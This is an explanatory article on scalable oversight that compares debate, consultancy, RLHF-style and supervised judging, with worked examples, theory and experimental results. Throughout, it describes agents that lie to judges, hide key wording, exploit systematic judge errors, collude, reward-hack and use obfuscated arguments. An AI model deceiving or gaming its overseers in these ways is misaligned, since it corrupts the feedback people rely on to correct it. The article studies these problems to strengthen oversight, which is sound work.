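# Debate, consultancy, RLHF-style judging and supervised judging: how well each rewards truthful answers

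## What are the four protocols, and how does each reward an answer?

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system good feedback on work that the overseer could not do and may not be able to check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a search for training protocols that use the growing abilities of AI systems to help people supervise those systems accurately. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chat assistants.) The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives a typical example, in which someone asks a system for a long report on public policy or scientific experiments but doesn't know the science well enough to tell whether the report is right. If that person decides the reward anyway, they will reward the system for a report that looks right to them, even if it is wrong.

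In each protocol, an agent (the stronger AI system) gives answers, and a judge (a person or weaker model) gives the verdict that becomes the agent's reward. The protocol sets who speaks and in what order, what the judge may ask, and how the verdict is converted into a numerical reward. The four protocols differ mainly in what the judge hears. In supervised judging, the judge decides without hearing from the agent. In RLHF-style judging, the judge reads one argument from the agent. In consultancy, the judge may also question the agent, and in debate, the judge hears the agent argue against an opponent.

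### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The simplest way to train a system on human judgement is imitation, the usual form of supervised learning. People supply answers, and training makes the system more likely to produce the same ones. In reinforcement learning, the system produces an answer and receives a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. People then only have to recognise the right answer instead of demonstrating it.

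*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presents debate as the last step in a progression of training methods for increasingly difficult tasks. In the first step, a person can do the task and the system copies the person. In the second, the person cannot do the task but can tell a good result from a bad one, as when a simulated robot has to do a backflip. In debate, the result itself may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to see, so a second system has to point it out, and the first may have to show that it is not really a flaw.

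Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled the second rung up to deep learning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models follows the same plan. Their agents played video games and controlled simulated robots. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned from those choices to predict which clip a person would prefer, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. The link between reward and preference is a formula that also underlies chess ratings:

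P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. If the totals are equal, each clip has a predicted probability of one half of being chosen. If one clip leads by one point, its probability is about 0.73. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. Using a reward model saves labour because people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the model scored the rest. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips, but with language models, people score or rank written responses.

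Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human judge with a language model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a judge model votes eight times, independently, on whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The agent's reward is the share of votes in its favour, so six votes out of eight give a reward of 0.75. With either kind of judge, the judge's errors affect the agent's reward. If the judge keeps making the same kind of error, the agent can learn to exploit it, so that its reward rises while its answers do not improve. Researchers call this reward hacking.

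Irving and colleagues meant debate as a way to train agents. After training, the agent can answer questions without a debate. Most experiments, however, have involved no training. Researchers prompt an existing model to play the agent, record the judge's verdict, and work out what reward that verdict would have produced. This takes far fewer resources, but it shows how a judge responds to the arguments current models write, which may differ from those an agent would learn to write if trained to win.

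### How experiments imitate an agent that knows more

An experiment on oversight needs a judge who knows less than the agent and an experimenter who knows the correct answer. There are two ways to make the judge know less than the agent.

Some experiments create an information gap, in which the agent can see evidence that the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and whatever the debaters quoted. Quotations were limited to 250 characters per turn, or at most 1.8% of an average story in each round. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge hardly helped the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues,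 2024) used the same collection of questions with language models as debaters, and added a tool that marks a quotation as verified when it matches the story word for word.

The other device is a capability gap, where the agent and judge see the same task but the agent is better at it. Experiments usually create this gap by using a strong model as the agent and a weak one as the judge. In one pairing from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the agent solves 62.5% of a set of abstract grid puzzles on its own and the judge solves 12.5%. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) also uses a weaker judge, and in some runs gives the agent a calculator that the judge does not have. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment, the agent starts slightly worse than the judge at solving the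 problems but soon overtakes it during training.

The choice between an information gap and a capability gap affects what an experiment can show. Under an information gap, the judge lacks facts that any honest speaker could supply, so almost any contact with the agent gives it new information. Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that superhuman systems will probably also differ from people in reasoning and skill, and that hiding a text from the judge does not reproduce this difference. A capability gap comes closer but is harder to set, because a judge nearly as good as the agent needs little help and a very weak one may not be able to follow the arguments.

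### One word problem under four protocols

For example, a bakery bakes 240 rolls, sells a quarter of them in the morning, and sells a third of what is left in the afternoon. How many remain? The true answer is 120, because the bakery sells 60 rolls in the morning, leaving 180, and another 60 in the afternoon. A plausible false answer is 100, which a hasty reader gets by taking a third of all 240 rolls for the afternoon and subtracting 60 and then 80.

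Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues built their test from pairs like this, using problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A language model wrote the false answers. It was told to base them on a misunderstanding of the problem, because an agent with a calculator would be unlikely to make a mistake in addition.

Suppose the judge always finishes by stating a probability for each answer, and the agent's reward is the probability the judge gives to the answer the agent put forward. The probabilities in the walk-through are invented to show where each reward comes from, so they aren't evidence about which protocol works better.

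In **supervised judging**, the judge reads the problem and works alone. It leans towards 120 but finds the other reading plausible, so its final opinion is 0.6 for 120 and 0.4 for 100. An agent that answers 120 receives a reward of 0.6, and an agent that answers 100 receives 0.4. The judge never reads any explanation the agent attaches, so a lying agent can't change the judge's opinion and can only guess what the judge believes and say that. Here the guess favours the truth because the judge happens to lean towards the right answer. A judge who had misread the problem and put 0.7 on 100 would give a reward of 0.7 for the false answer and 0.3 for the true one, however well the agent understood the problem.

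In **RLHF-style judging**, the agent writes one argument, which the judge reads before deciding. An honest agent writes that 60 rolls go in the morning, 180 are left, a third of 180 is 60, and 120 remain. The judge can follow each step and gives 120 a probability of 0.85, which is the agent's reward. A lying agent writes that a quarter of 240 is 60, a third of 240 is 80, and 240 minus 140 is 100. The calculations are correct, but the agent has ignored the words "of what is left". The judge gives 100 a probability of 0.55, so the lie earns a reward of 0.55. The two rewards add up to more than one because they come from separate runs, one with an argument for 120 and the other with an argument for 100.

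The judge cannot ask questions, and its opinion is final once it has read the argument. Apart from the problem itself, the judge reads only what the lying agent writes, and the agent can choose what to leave out. In the simplified code that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give for this protocol and supervised judging, this protocol has just two steps that supervised judging lacks: the agent writes its argument, and the program adds that argument to what the judge reads.

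**Consultancy.** After reading the argument for 100, the judge asks whether the afternoon's third is a third of all the rolls or of those still on the shelf. An honest agent defending 120 would point to the wording and repeat the subtraction, and the judge's confidence in 120 might rise to 0.9. A lying agent defending 100 may reply that both fractions describe the day's baking and that "what is left" only says when the sale took place. If the judge accepts this, the agent's reward rises to 0.65. A more careful judge would reread the problem, find the reply absurd and lower the reward to 0.2. By asking questions, the judge can expose a lying agent, but can also show it which doubt it has to remove.

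The judge's opinion becomes final only when the exchange ends. Some experiments fix the number of turns, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried two and four. Michael and colleagues let the judge choose when to stop, and the judge's score fell slightly with each extra round. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that consultancy resembles an ordinary encounter with an AI system, in which one person questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer.

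**Debate.** Two agents argue before the judge, one for 120 and one for 100. After the opening arguments, the first agent replies that its opponent took a third of 240, although only 180 rolls were left when the afternoon began. The second may repeat that both fractions refer to the whole batch, and may attack the first agent's reading. The judge then gives 120 a probability of 0.8, so the agent that defended 120 receives 0.8 and its opponent 0.2. A single run sets both rewards, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The lying agent still chooses its own words, and it can now also cast doubt on the true argument, which it can't do when it speaks alone. But its opponent can answer what it says. Irving and colleagues base their hope for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

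| Protocol | Who addresses the judge | May the judge ask questions? | When the judge's opinion is final | Payment for 120 / for 100 in the example | What a lying agent can influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised judging | Nobody | No | Before any contact with the agent | 0.6 / 0.4 | Nothing; it can only predict the judge |
| RLHF-style judging | One agent, once | No | After one argument | 0.85 / 0.55 | The only argument the judge reads |
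| Consultancy | One agent, over several turns | Yes | After the last reply | 0.9 / 0.65 | The argument and the replies to the judge's doubts |
| Debate | Two opposed agents | Only in some versions | After both sides have finished | 0.8 / 0.2 | Its own case and its attack on the other, both open to rebuttal |

Experiments do not always use the judge's probability itself as the reward. Kenton and colleagues' training experiment comes closest, rewarding each side with its share of judge votes, r for one and 1 − r for the other. Michael and colleagues scored debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, which in the bakery debate would be about −0.32 for the honest side and −2.32 for the liar. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also use logarithms in their theory, but they computed their results with a negative Brier score. For two answers this is −2(1 − p)²,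 which gives −0.08 and −1.28 in the same debate. The logarithm falls to minus infinity when a judge gives an answer zero probability, while the Brier score stays finite. Under all these rules, an agent's reward rises as the judge believes it more, but the two debaters' rewards add up to a constant only when they are bare probabilities or vote shares.

### Assigned roles and open roles

In the example, someone had to make an agent argue for 100. An agent has an assigned role when the experimenter tells it which answer to defend. To learn how much reward a lie would get, the experimenter runs the same question twice, once with each answer, or assigns the answers at random. Michael and colleagues gave the consultant the false answer half of the time and called this a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which the agent is openly dishonest whenever it has the wrong side. An agent in real RLHF may well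 be right more than half of the time.

In an open role, the agent chooses which answer to defend. It would work out the bakery problem, usually arrive at 120 and defend that. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that an overseer can let even a potentially scheming AI choose its side, provided that training pushes it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Kenton and colleagues (2024) took up the idea and added open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other is given the opposite one. They reconstructed the choice from existing runs, selecting those in which the assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly.

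Assigned roles show how well deception would be rewarded, but only as far as a present-day model can play a deceiver, and Kenton and colleagues note that training for honesty may have made their models poor at it. Open roles are closer to how an agent would behave in training, but they make it hard to separate the judge's skill from the agent's accuracy, since a judge who believes everything will look accurate as long as the agent is usually right.

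### Turn order and the judge's voice

Debates may be simultaneous or sequential. In a simultaneous round, the debaters write without seeing each other's arguments for that round, which then appear together. In a sequential round, the second debater reads the first's argument and can reply to it immediately, so it has the last word if the debate ends there. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings, after which the debaters took turns.

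Khan and colleagues distinguish plain debate from interactive debate, in which the judge may comment or question either side after each round. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' study could always do this, and they also had to show both debaters their current probabilities on every turn. Judges can therefore ask questions in both debate and consultancy, and the difference is that debate has an opponent.

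In Irving and colleagues' original game, both agents state an answer, possibly the same one, and then take turns making short statements. The judge then decides who said the most true and useful things. Later experiments usually fix one true and one false answer in advance instead, and ask the judge which is correct. This makes scoring easy but excludes the many tasks that have no ready-made pair of answers.

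### Proposer-critic debate

Proposer-critic debate handles such tasks. One agent, the proposer, gives an answer, another, the critic, assesses or attacks it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. If the proposer answers 100, the critic only has to show that the afternoon's third applies to 180 rolls, and nobody has to defend 120.

How hard the critic has to attack varies a good deal. In Elasky and colleagues' version, the critic first decides whether it agrees with the proposer and keeps to that stance. If it agrees, the two can win or lose together. Elasky and colleagues describe their critic as closer to a verifier than to an advocate. Kenton and colleagues kept the two opposed in their 2026 training runs by giving the critic a reward of 1 − r, which is higher when the judge turns against the solution. They tried one instruction that told the critic to present the strongest evidence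 against the solution, and another that told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that matter. The reward still favoured rejection, so it conflicted with the second instruction whenever the solution was right.

The same model played both parts in those runs, under different prompts, and learned from both. Debate-AB consists of a solution and one critique, and Debate-ABA adds a rebuttal by the proposer.

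### What the literature calls them

All four protocols have more than one name, and some of the names mislead. The table sorts them by what the judge actually hears.

| Protocol | Names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Supervised judging | NaiveJudge (Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues); for the judge's part alone, naive judge (Khan and colleagues), "QA without article" (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) and, more loosely, Direct QA (Elasky and colleagues) |
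| RLHF-style judging | Propaganda (Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues); openings-only consultancy (Elasky and colleagues); RLAIF-A, the single-player baseline (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) |
| Consultancy | Consultancy (Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues; also Kenton and colleagues, 2024, who add open consultancy) |
| Debate | Debate and interactive debate (Khan and colleagues); open debate (Kenton and colleagues, 2024); proposer-critic debate (Elasky and colleagues); Debate-AB and Debate-ABA (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) |

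Supervised judging grew out of ordinary supervised learning. Other researchers had used an unaided judge as a baseline for accuracy, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues turned this into a protocol by also rewarding an agent for agreeing with that judge. Direct QA is only loosely a form of supervised judging, because the judge model solves the task from scratch without candidate answers to choose between.

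RLHF-style judging simplifies the method that Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. The judge sees one answer and estimates how likely it is to be right, whereas people in RLHF usually compare or rank several outputs. RLHF also trains the agent on a learned reward model's prediction of people's approval, so the agent can exploit both the people's mistakes and the model's. If the raters had preferred the shorter, wrong solution to the bakery problem, the reward model would have learned to score such solutions highly, even on problems no person had looked at. A comparison in RLHF shows the judge two outputs, as a debate does, but neither output replies to the other.

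Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a baseline for debate, which Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018. The term has since broadened. In the "open consultancy" of Elasky and colleagues, the proposer gives an answer and then defends it in two speeches. The judge asks no questions, because preliminary tests showed that questions had no significant effect on accuracy. This makes the protocol RLHF-style judging with a longer argument. Their openings-only version also removes the speeches, so the judge sees only the problem and the proposed solution, as a bare language-model judge in RLAIF usually does.

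## What can each protocol achieve in theory?

Irving and colleagues argue that training two agents to debate each other will teach both to tell the truth, even on questions the judge could not answer alone. Their argument has four premises: the game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss; both agents find the best arguments available; a lie is harder to defend than to refute; and the judge can settle the last step in dispute, however hard the original question was. If all four hold, a lying agent's opponent can expose the lie and earns reward by doing so, which makes giving true answers and defending them convincingly the best strategy for both agents.

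"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. A judge who stopped after Alice's reply would have chosen Alaska without knowing about the express service, so the debate should continue until neither agent expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice also loses if she switches to Hawaii halfway through, because that concedes that Alaska was not the best answer. Making agents lose for switching keeps debates short, because they follow one line of argument to its end and the judge never has to read a list of everything relevant to the choice.

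### Do the four premises hold?

The game's designer can choose rewards that make it **zero-sum**. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seem honest, but rejected this because the agents could then collude on a consistent set of lies. However, if only winning counts, an agent that is behind has nothing to lose by trying a misleading argument that might work. A graded score, in which a misleading argument loses more points than a weak one, reduces that temptation but makes the judge's task harder.

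**Playing well** requires agents of similar strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Michael and colleagues point to American criminal trials, where unequal resources between prosecution and defence distort outcomes. Irving and colleagues propose using the same model on both sides. That equalises strength, but both copies have the same gaps in knowledge, so Bob may miss Alice's honest mistakes.

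Irving and colleagues treat whether a lie is harder to defend than to refute as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. They ran a test with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Two agents named different digits at the start, then took turns revealing pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. When the agents chose the pixels in a debate, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar could win with any wrong verdict, not only the digit it had named, the honest agent's share fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Much of the honest agent's advantage therefore came from holding the liar to one digit. The agents also could not misreport a pixel, whereas an agent arguing in words can invent evidence.

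Irving and colleagues expect the reward in debate to make honesty the better strategy, which it will do only if lies are harder to defend than the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate works only if one of the two models is truthful, which may be unrealistic, but Irving and colleagues do not assume that either agent has an honest character.

Whether **the judge can settle the last step** depends on the person and the subject. Suppose two agents dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. They can narrow the dispute to a single inference whose form the judge can check without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues leave open whether people check such inferences reliably. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. Some conclusions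 rest on many weak pieces of evidence, with no decisive step to check. For those, they suggest that one agent state how strong each piece is, so that the other can attack any overstatement.

### What can a judge decide alone, with one argument, and with a debate?

Irving and colleagues also compare the protocols using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program, H, that reads a statement and returns true or false. H runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. The agents have unlimited computing power.

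H can answer some questions alone, such as whether 15 is prime. These questions form the class P, and the answer to a question q is H(q).

For other questions, H can check an answer that it might not be able to find. Suppose the question is whether 8,051 has a factor between 50 and 90. An agent offers 83, and H confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051. H could find a factor this small by searching, but nobody knows a fast way to factor a number with hundreds of digits. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. In symbols, the answer is yes if ∃x H(q, x), meaning that H accepts some x as proof.

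Debate can settle questions that have no short proof H could check alone. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 0 to 15, and Alice says seven when the true answer is six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the upper half contains only 11 and 13, so he challenges it. Alice then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second claim. She claims one prime in 12–13 and one in 14–15, and he challenges the second claim again. Alice has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime, and picks 15. H checks only that number and finds that 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

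H did a few additions and tested one number. Each extra halving doubles the range the agents can argue about, so 60 halvings cover about a billion billion numbers. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has an answer, and so on until H accepts.

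Irving and colleagues match P to supervised learning, NP to reinforcement learning with one agent, and PSPACE to debate. Supervised judging corresponds to P because a perfectly trained agent would only reproduce the judge's own opinion, at best without the judge's random mistakes. RLHF-style judging corresponds to NP because the judge checks one argument, but how well this match holds depends on how reliably the judge checks. H never accepts a false factor, whereas the judge in the bakery example leaned towards a false answer after reading one plausible argument.

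Irving and colleagues present all of this as an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Mathematicians have not proved that the three classes differ, although most believe they do.

### Could questioning one agent work as well as a debate?

Consultancy is outside that progression, but it resembles an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover that may be lying tries to convince a limited verifier who questions it. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. So in principle, questioning a single agent can achieve as much as a debate.

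The proof depends on random questions. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out the whole conversation in advance, and the verifier would learn no more than from one written argument, as in NP. Shamir's verifier turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, such as x² + 3x + 1, and asks for their values at random points. Two different polynomials of degree two agree at no more than two points, so a verifier that checks one of a thousand points at random will catch a false polynomial at least 99.8% of the time.

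A judge in a consultancy usually asks about whatever seems doubtful. Zhang and colleagues worked out when such a conversation gives grounds for accepting a claim. They count a question as evidence only if it has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the agent replies. Suppose an agent says that a conference schedule meets all 200 of its requirements. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty schedule has at least a 1/200 chance of failing. Asking the agent how it avoided conflicts may help the organiser choose what to check next, but it adds no evidence in this sense. The judge's question about "what is left" in the bakery problem also has no known minimum chance of exposing a lie, because the agent can invent a reply.

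People also make mistakes when they check. In Zhang and colleagues' model, each check makes it harder for a false claim to survive but gives a true claim another chance to fail. If each round has a 95% chance that the agent answers adequately and the person checks correctly, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 60% chance of passing ten rounds.

| Protocol | Counterpart in theory | Problems within reach | What the result requires |
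|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised judging | The judge alone | P | The judge can solve the problem |
| RLHF-style judging | One written proof | NP | The judge never accepts a false proof |
| Consultancy with predictable questions | A proof written in advance | NP | The judge never accepts a false proof |
| Consultancy with exact random checks | An interactive proof | PSPACE | The task has a full mathematical definition |
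| Debate | A game between two unlimited agents | PSPACE | Both play perfectly, and the judge can settle the last step |

Shamir's method has a more basic limitation when the task depends on human judgement. Its algebra requires a formula for the whole computation, and nobody can write a formula for what a person would think of a contract clause. Theorists model such judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that Shamir's theorem is false once computations may consult an arbitrary oracle. The theorem about debate still holds because the opponent locates the disputed step without any algebra, and this is the strongest theoretical reason for adding a second agent.

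Chen and colleagues recovered part of the single-agent result by restricting the tasks. They require a computation to be robust, meaning that its outcome stays the same when a small share of the human answers is wrong. A liar then has to falsify many answers to change the outcome, and spot checks will probably find at least one. If a false result requires more than 1% of the answers to be wrong, 300 random checks will miss them all less than 5% of the time. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, made the checking more efficient by restoring the agent to a saved state before each question, so that it can't adapt its answers to earlier ones. In a trial that again used a digit-recognising network as the oracle, the verifier consulted it about 76 times, even for a computation that used it 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the agent can store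 information somewhere that the verifier does not reset. Both schemes differ greatly from consultancy, where a judge talks with the consultant, because a program runs the questioning and consults a person only on isolated points.

### What if neither agent can find the flaw?

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range contained the error. Knowing this for a large range takes enormous computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, so a liar can make an argument whose flaw nobody can find. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

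Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate this problem with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Their example is a number hundreds of digits long, the product of two large random primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides all the smaller numbers into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which. He picks an interval, Alice divides it again, and he almost certainly ends up at a number that is not a factor. The judge sees Alice proved right at every step. Because Alice can easily defend a lie that Bob has practically no way to refute, the central premise of debate fails even when the two agents are equally strong. Brown-Cohen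 and colleagues note that the problem also arose in earlier experiments, without anyone building it in.

**Doubly-efficient debate**, the 2023 proposal, avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't use the prime-number trick, because listing every possible factor would take her far too long. An honest agent can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

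The human judgements may also vary at random. For example, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning and excludes one, predicting that three quarters of raters would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine that study, and Alice wins if their answers are close enough to her prediction. This version requires that small changes in the raters' probabilities have only a limited effect on the final result, and it needs more judgements when that effect is larger. Both versions assume that the agents can predict human judgement accurately and that a complete, checkable argument exists. A very capable system may reach correct answers for which it has no such argument.

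In **prover-estimator debate**, Alice (the prover) still divides a claim into parts, but Bob (the estimator) no longer has to find the false one. Instead, he gives a probability for each part. Alice then chooses a part and says whether his probability is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. The debate continues on that part until it reaches a question for the human judge.

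Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten parts, of which exactly one is false, and neither agent knows which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and gives each a 90% probability of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she repeats this at the next level, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so obfuscation gains her almost nothing.

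But a dishonest Bob could use the same reply against a true argument, so Alice, the honest side, needs a stable argument to prevent this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing the probability of each part by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. With ρ = 4, Bob can't deny a true conclusion outright without misjudging some part by at least 0.25, which gives Alice an error worth pointing out. Alice also has to know the answers to the parts she puts forward. If her argument is true but unstable, she loses, so the protocol rejects some correct answers to keep out false ones.

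The guarantee against lies holds on average over many questions. Bob's workload rises steeply with the number of parts, as the bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q parts, or about a billion for ten. The proof of the main theorem failed in an earlier version because of how that version defined stability, and three of the paper's present authors found and corrected the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After Alice divides her claim into parts, Bob either objects that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a part at random for further debate. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong and Bob has at least about a one-in-four chance of picking one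 of them. If Alice says that only 50 do, Bob's chance could be as low as one in 50, but he can win by objecting, because a single bad paper would overturn her claim. The same objection defeats the prime-number trick if Alice uses a hundred intervals, since one false interval would overturn her conclusion.

If Bob has a one-in-four chance of following a lie at each division, he follows it through three levels with probability 1/64. About 190 repetitions would catch the lie 95% of the time, whereas checking everything would mean inspecting 970,299 items if Alice divides each claim into 99 parts at all three levels. This guarantee holds for each individual question. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can solve these problems with substantially fewer queries.

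The sensitivity rule again excludes sensitive arguments. A mathematical proof with a thousand necessary steps fails if any one of them fails, so a debater who divides it into those steps loses even when the proof is correct. Doubly-efficient debate could handle that proof, provided that Alice writes it out in full.

### What if the judge makes the same mistake every time?

All these protocols treat the human answer to the final question as the truth. They can tolerate random mistakes, because asking again or asking more people averages them out. Systematic mistakes allow reward hacking, because an agent can steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. A judge who is wrong about only 1% of questions could then be wrong in far more than 1% of debates. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to a judge who errs on some fixed set of questions.

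Irving and colleagues' digit experiment already contained an example of liars exploiting a weakness that the rules prevented their opponents from correcting. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely over the ten digits. In debates, the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The agents could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest one could not show the dark gap that would have ruled out an 8.

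Rhetorical devices can also sway human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to read one debate each about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a device such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. On average, these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single device. It also probably overstates the danger for debate, because Liu and colleagues selected devices that had swayed at least one of six model judges, and left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the device.

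One possible remedy is to use several judges, and Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among people chosen at random. The reasoning goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) states the theorem for jurors who decide independently and are each right more than half of the time: the accuracy of their majority vote increases with the size of the jury and approaches certainty. Eleven independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time reach the correct verdict by majority vote about 75% of the time.

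The theorem also works in reverse. If a debater finds a question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, the same jury is right about 25% of the time, and adding jurors makes it worse. A jury protects against this only if its members have different weaknesses. Model judges may share theirs. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, 60–65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong solutions they had accepted, and two of those three judges came from the same model family. If all the judges on a jury lean towards acceptance, a lying agent would have much the same opportunity as with one such judge.

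### From an equilibrium to a trained model

The theorems concern Nash equilibria, in which neither agent can earn more by changing its own strategy alone. If honesty is an equilibrium, honest agents have no reason to change, but training may never produce such agents. Training adjusts a model in small steps and stops well short of perfect play. Irving and colleagues hope that agents close to the equilibrium will overlook some arguments but not deliberately mislead the judge, though they have no proof of this.

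They also describe how training could go round in circles. Once both agents are honest, neither practises exposing lies, so they lose that skill. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a collection of earlier opponents can help, because some of them still lie, but it does not guarantee stability.

The protocols also differ in their type of equilibrium. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best reply to it. Bob's winning reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways, and he needs a new one whenever she changes her strategy. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice for each agent whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they support the claim with theory, not training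 runs.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that developers could use Alice's average reward to judge whether training has worked, because their theorem shows that she can reach a certain threshold only by answering correctly often enough. For a debate with d levels, the threshold is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256, while the reward in a single debate can be as large as 1, so developers would need a great many debates to tell success from noise. The threshold also holds only if the human judgements in the last round are correct. If the judges share a mistake and Alice has learned to exploit it, her average reward could pass the threshold while her answers are false.

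## How can one measure whether a protocol rewards truth?

The theorems concern agents that play perfectly, but experimenters have only present-day models and a judge's verdicts. They need to infer from those verdicts whether training on them would push an agent towards true answers. Most experiments report judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. This is the right measure for someone who wants to use a protocol to reach a decision, but it can be very misleading as a measure of what an agent would learn.

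### When judge accuracy misleads

Suppose an agent answers 93 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge believes whatever the agent says. The judge is then 93% accurate. But the agent would have received the same reward for a false answer to any question, so training on these verdicts gives it no reason to tell the truth. If the agent began to lie, the judge's accuracy would fall sharply while the agent's reward stayed the same.

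Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, call for testing whether a protocol does better than deferring to the model. The judge in this example would fail such a test because it only defers.

In random consultancy, the experimenter assigns the consultant a true or false answer by chance, so a judge who believes everything is right only half of the time. Random consultancy therefore exposes credulous judges, but it is a weak baseline for debate. In half of the runs, the judge hears a case only for the false answer, while in a debate somebody always argues for the truth. Debate could produce more accurate judgments even if the debaters' replies to each other were worthless. Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with a judge who answers alone, which shows whether the debate helped at all but not whether the rebuttals did. To isolate the rebuttals, an experimenter could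 compare full debates with ones where the judge sees only the two opening arguments.

### Should the consultant choose its own side?

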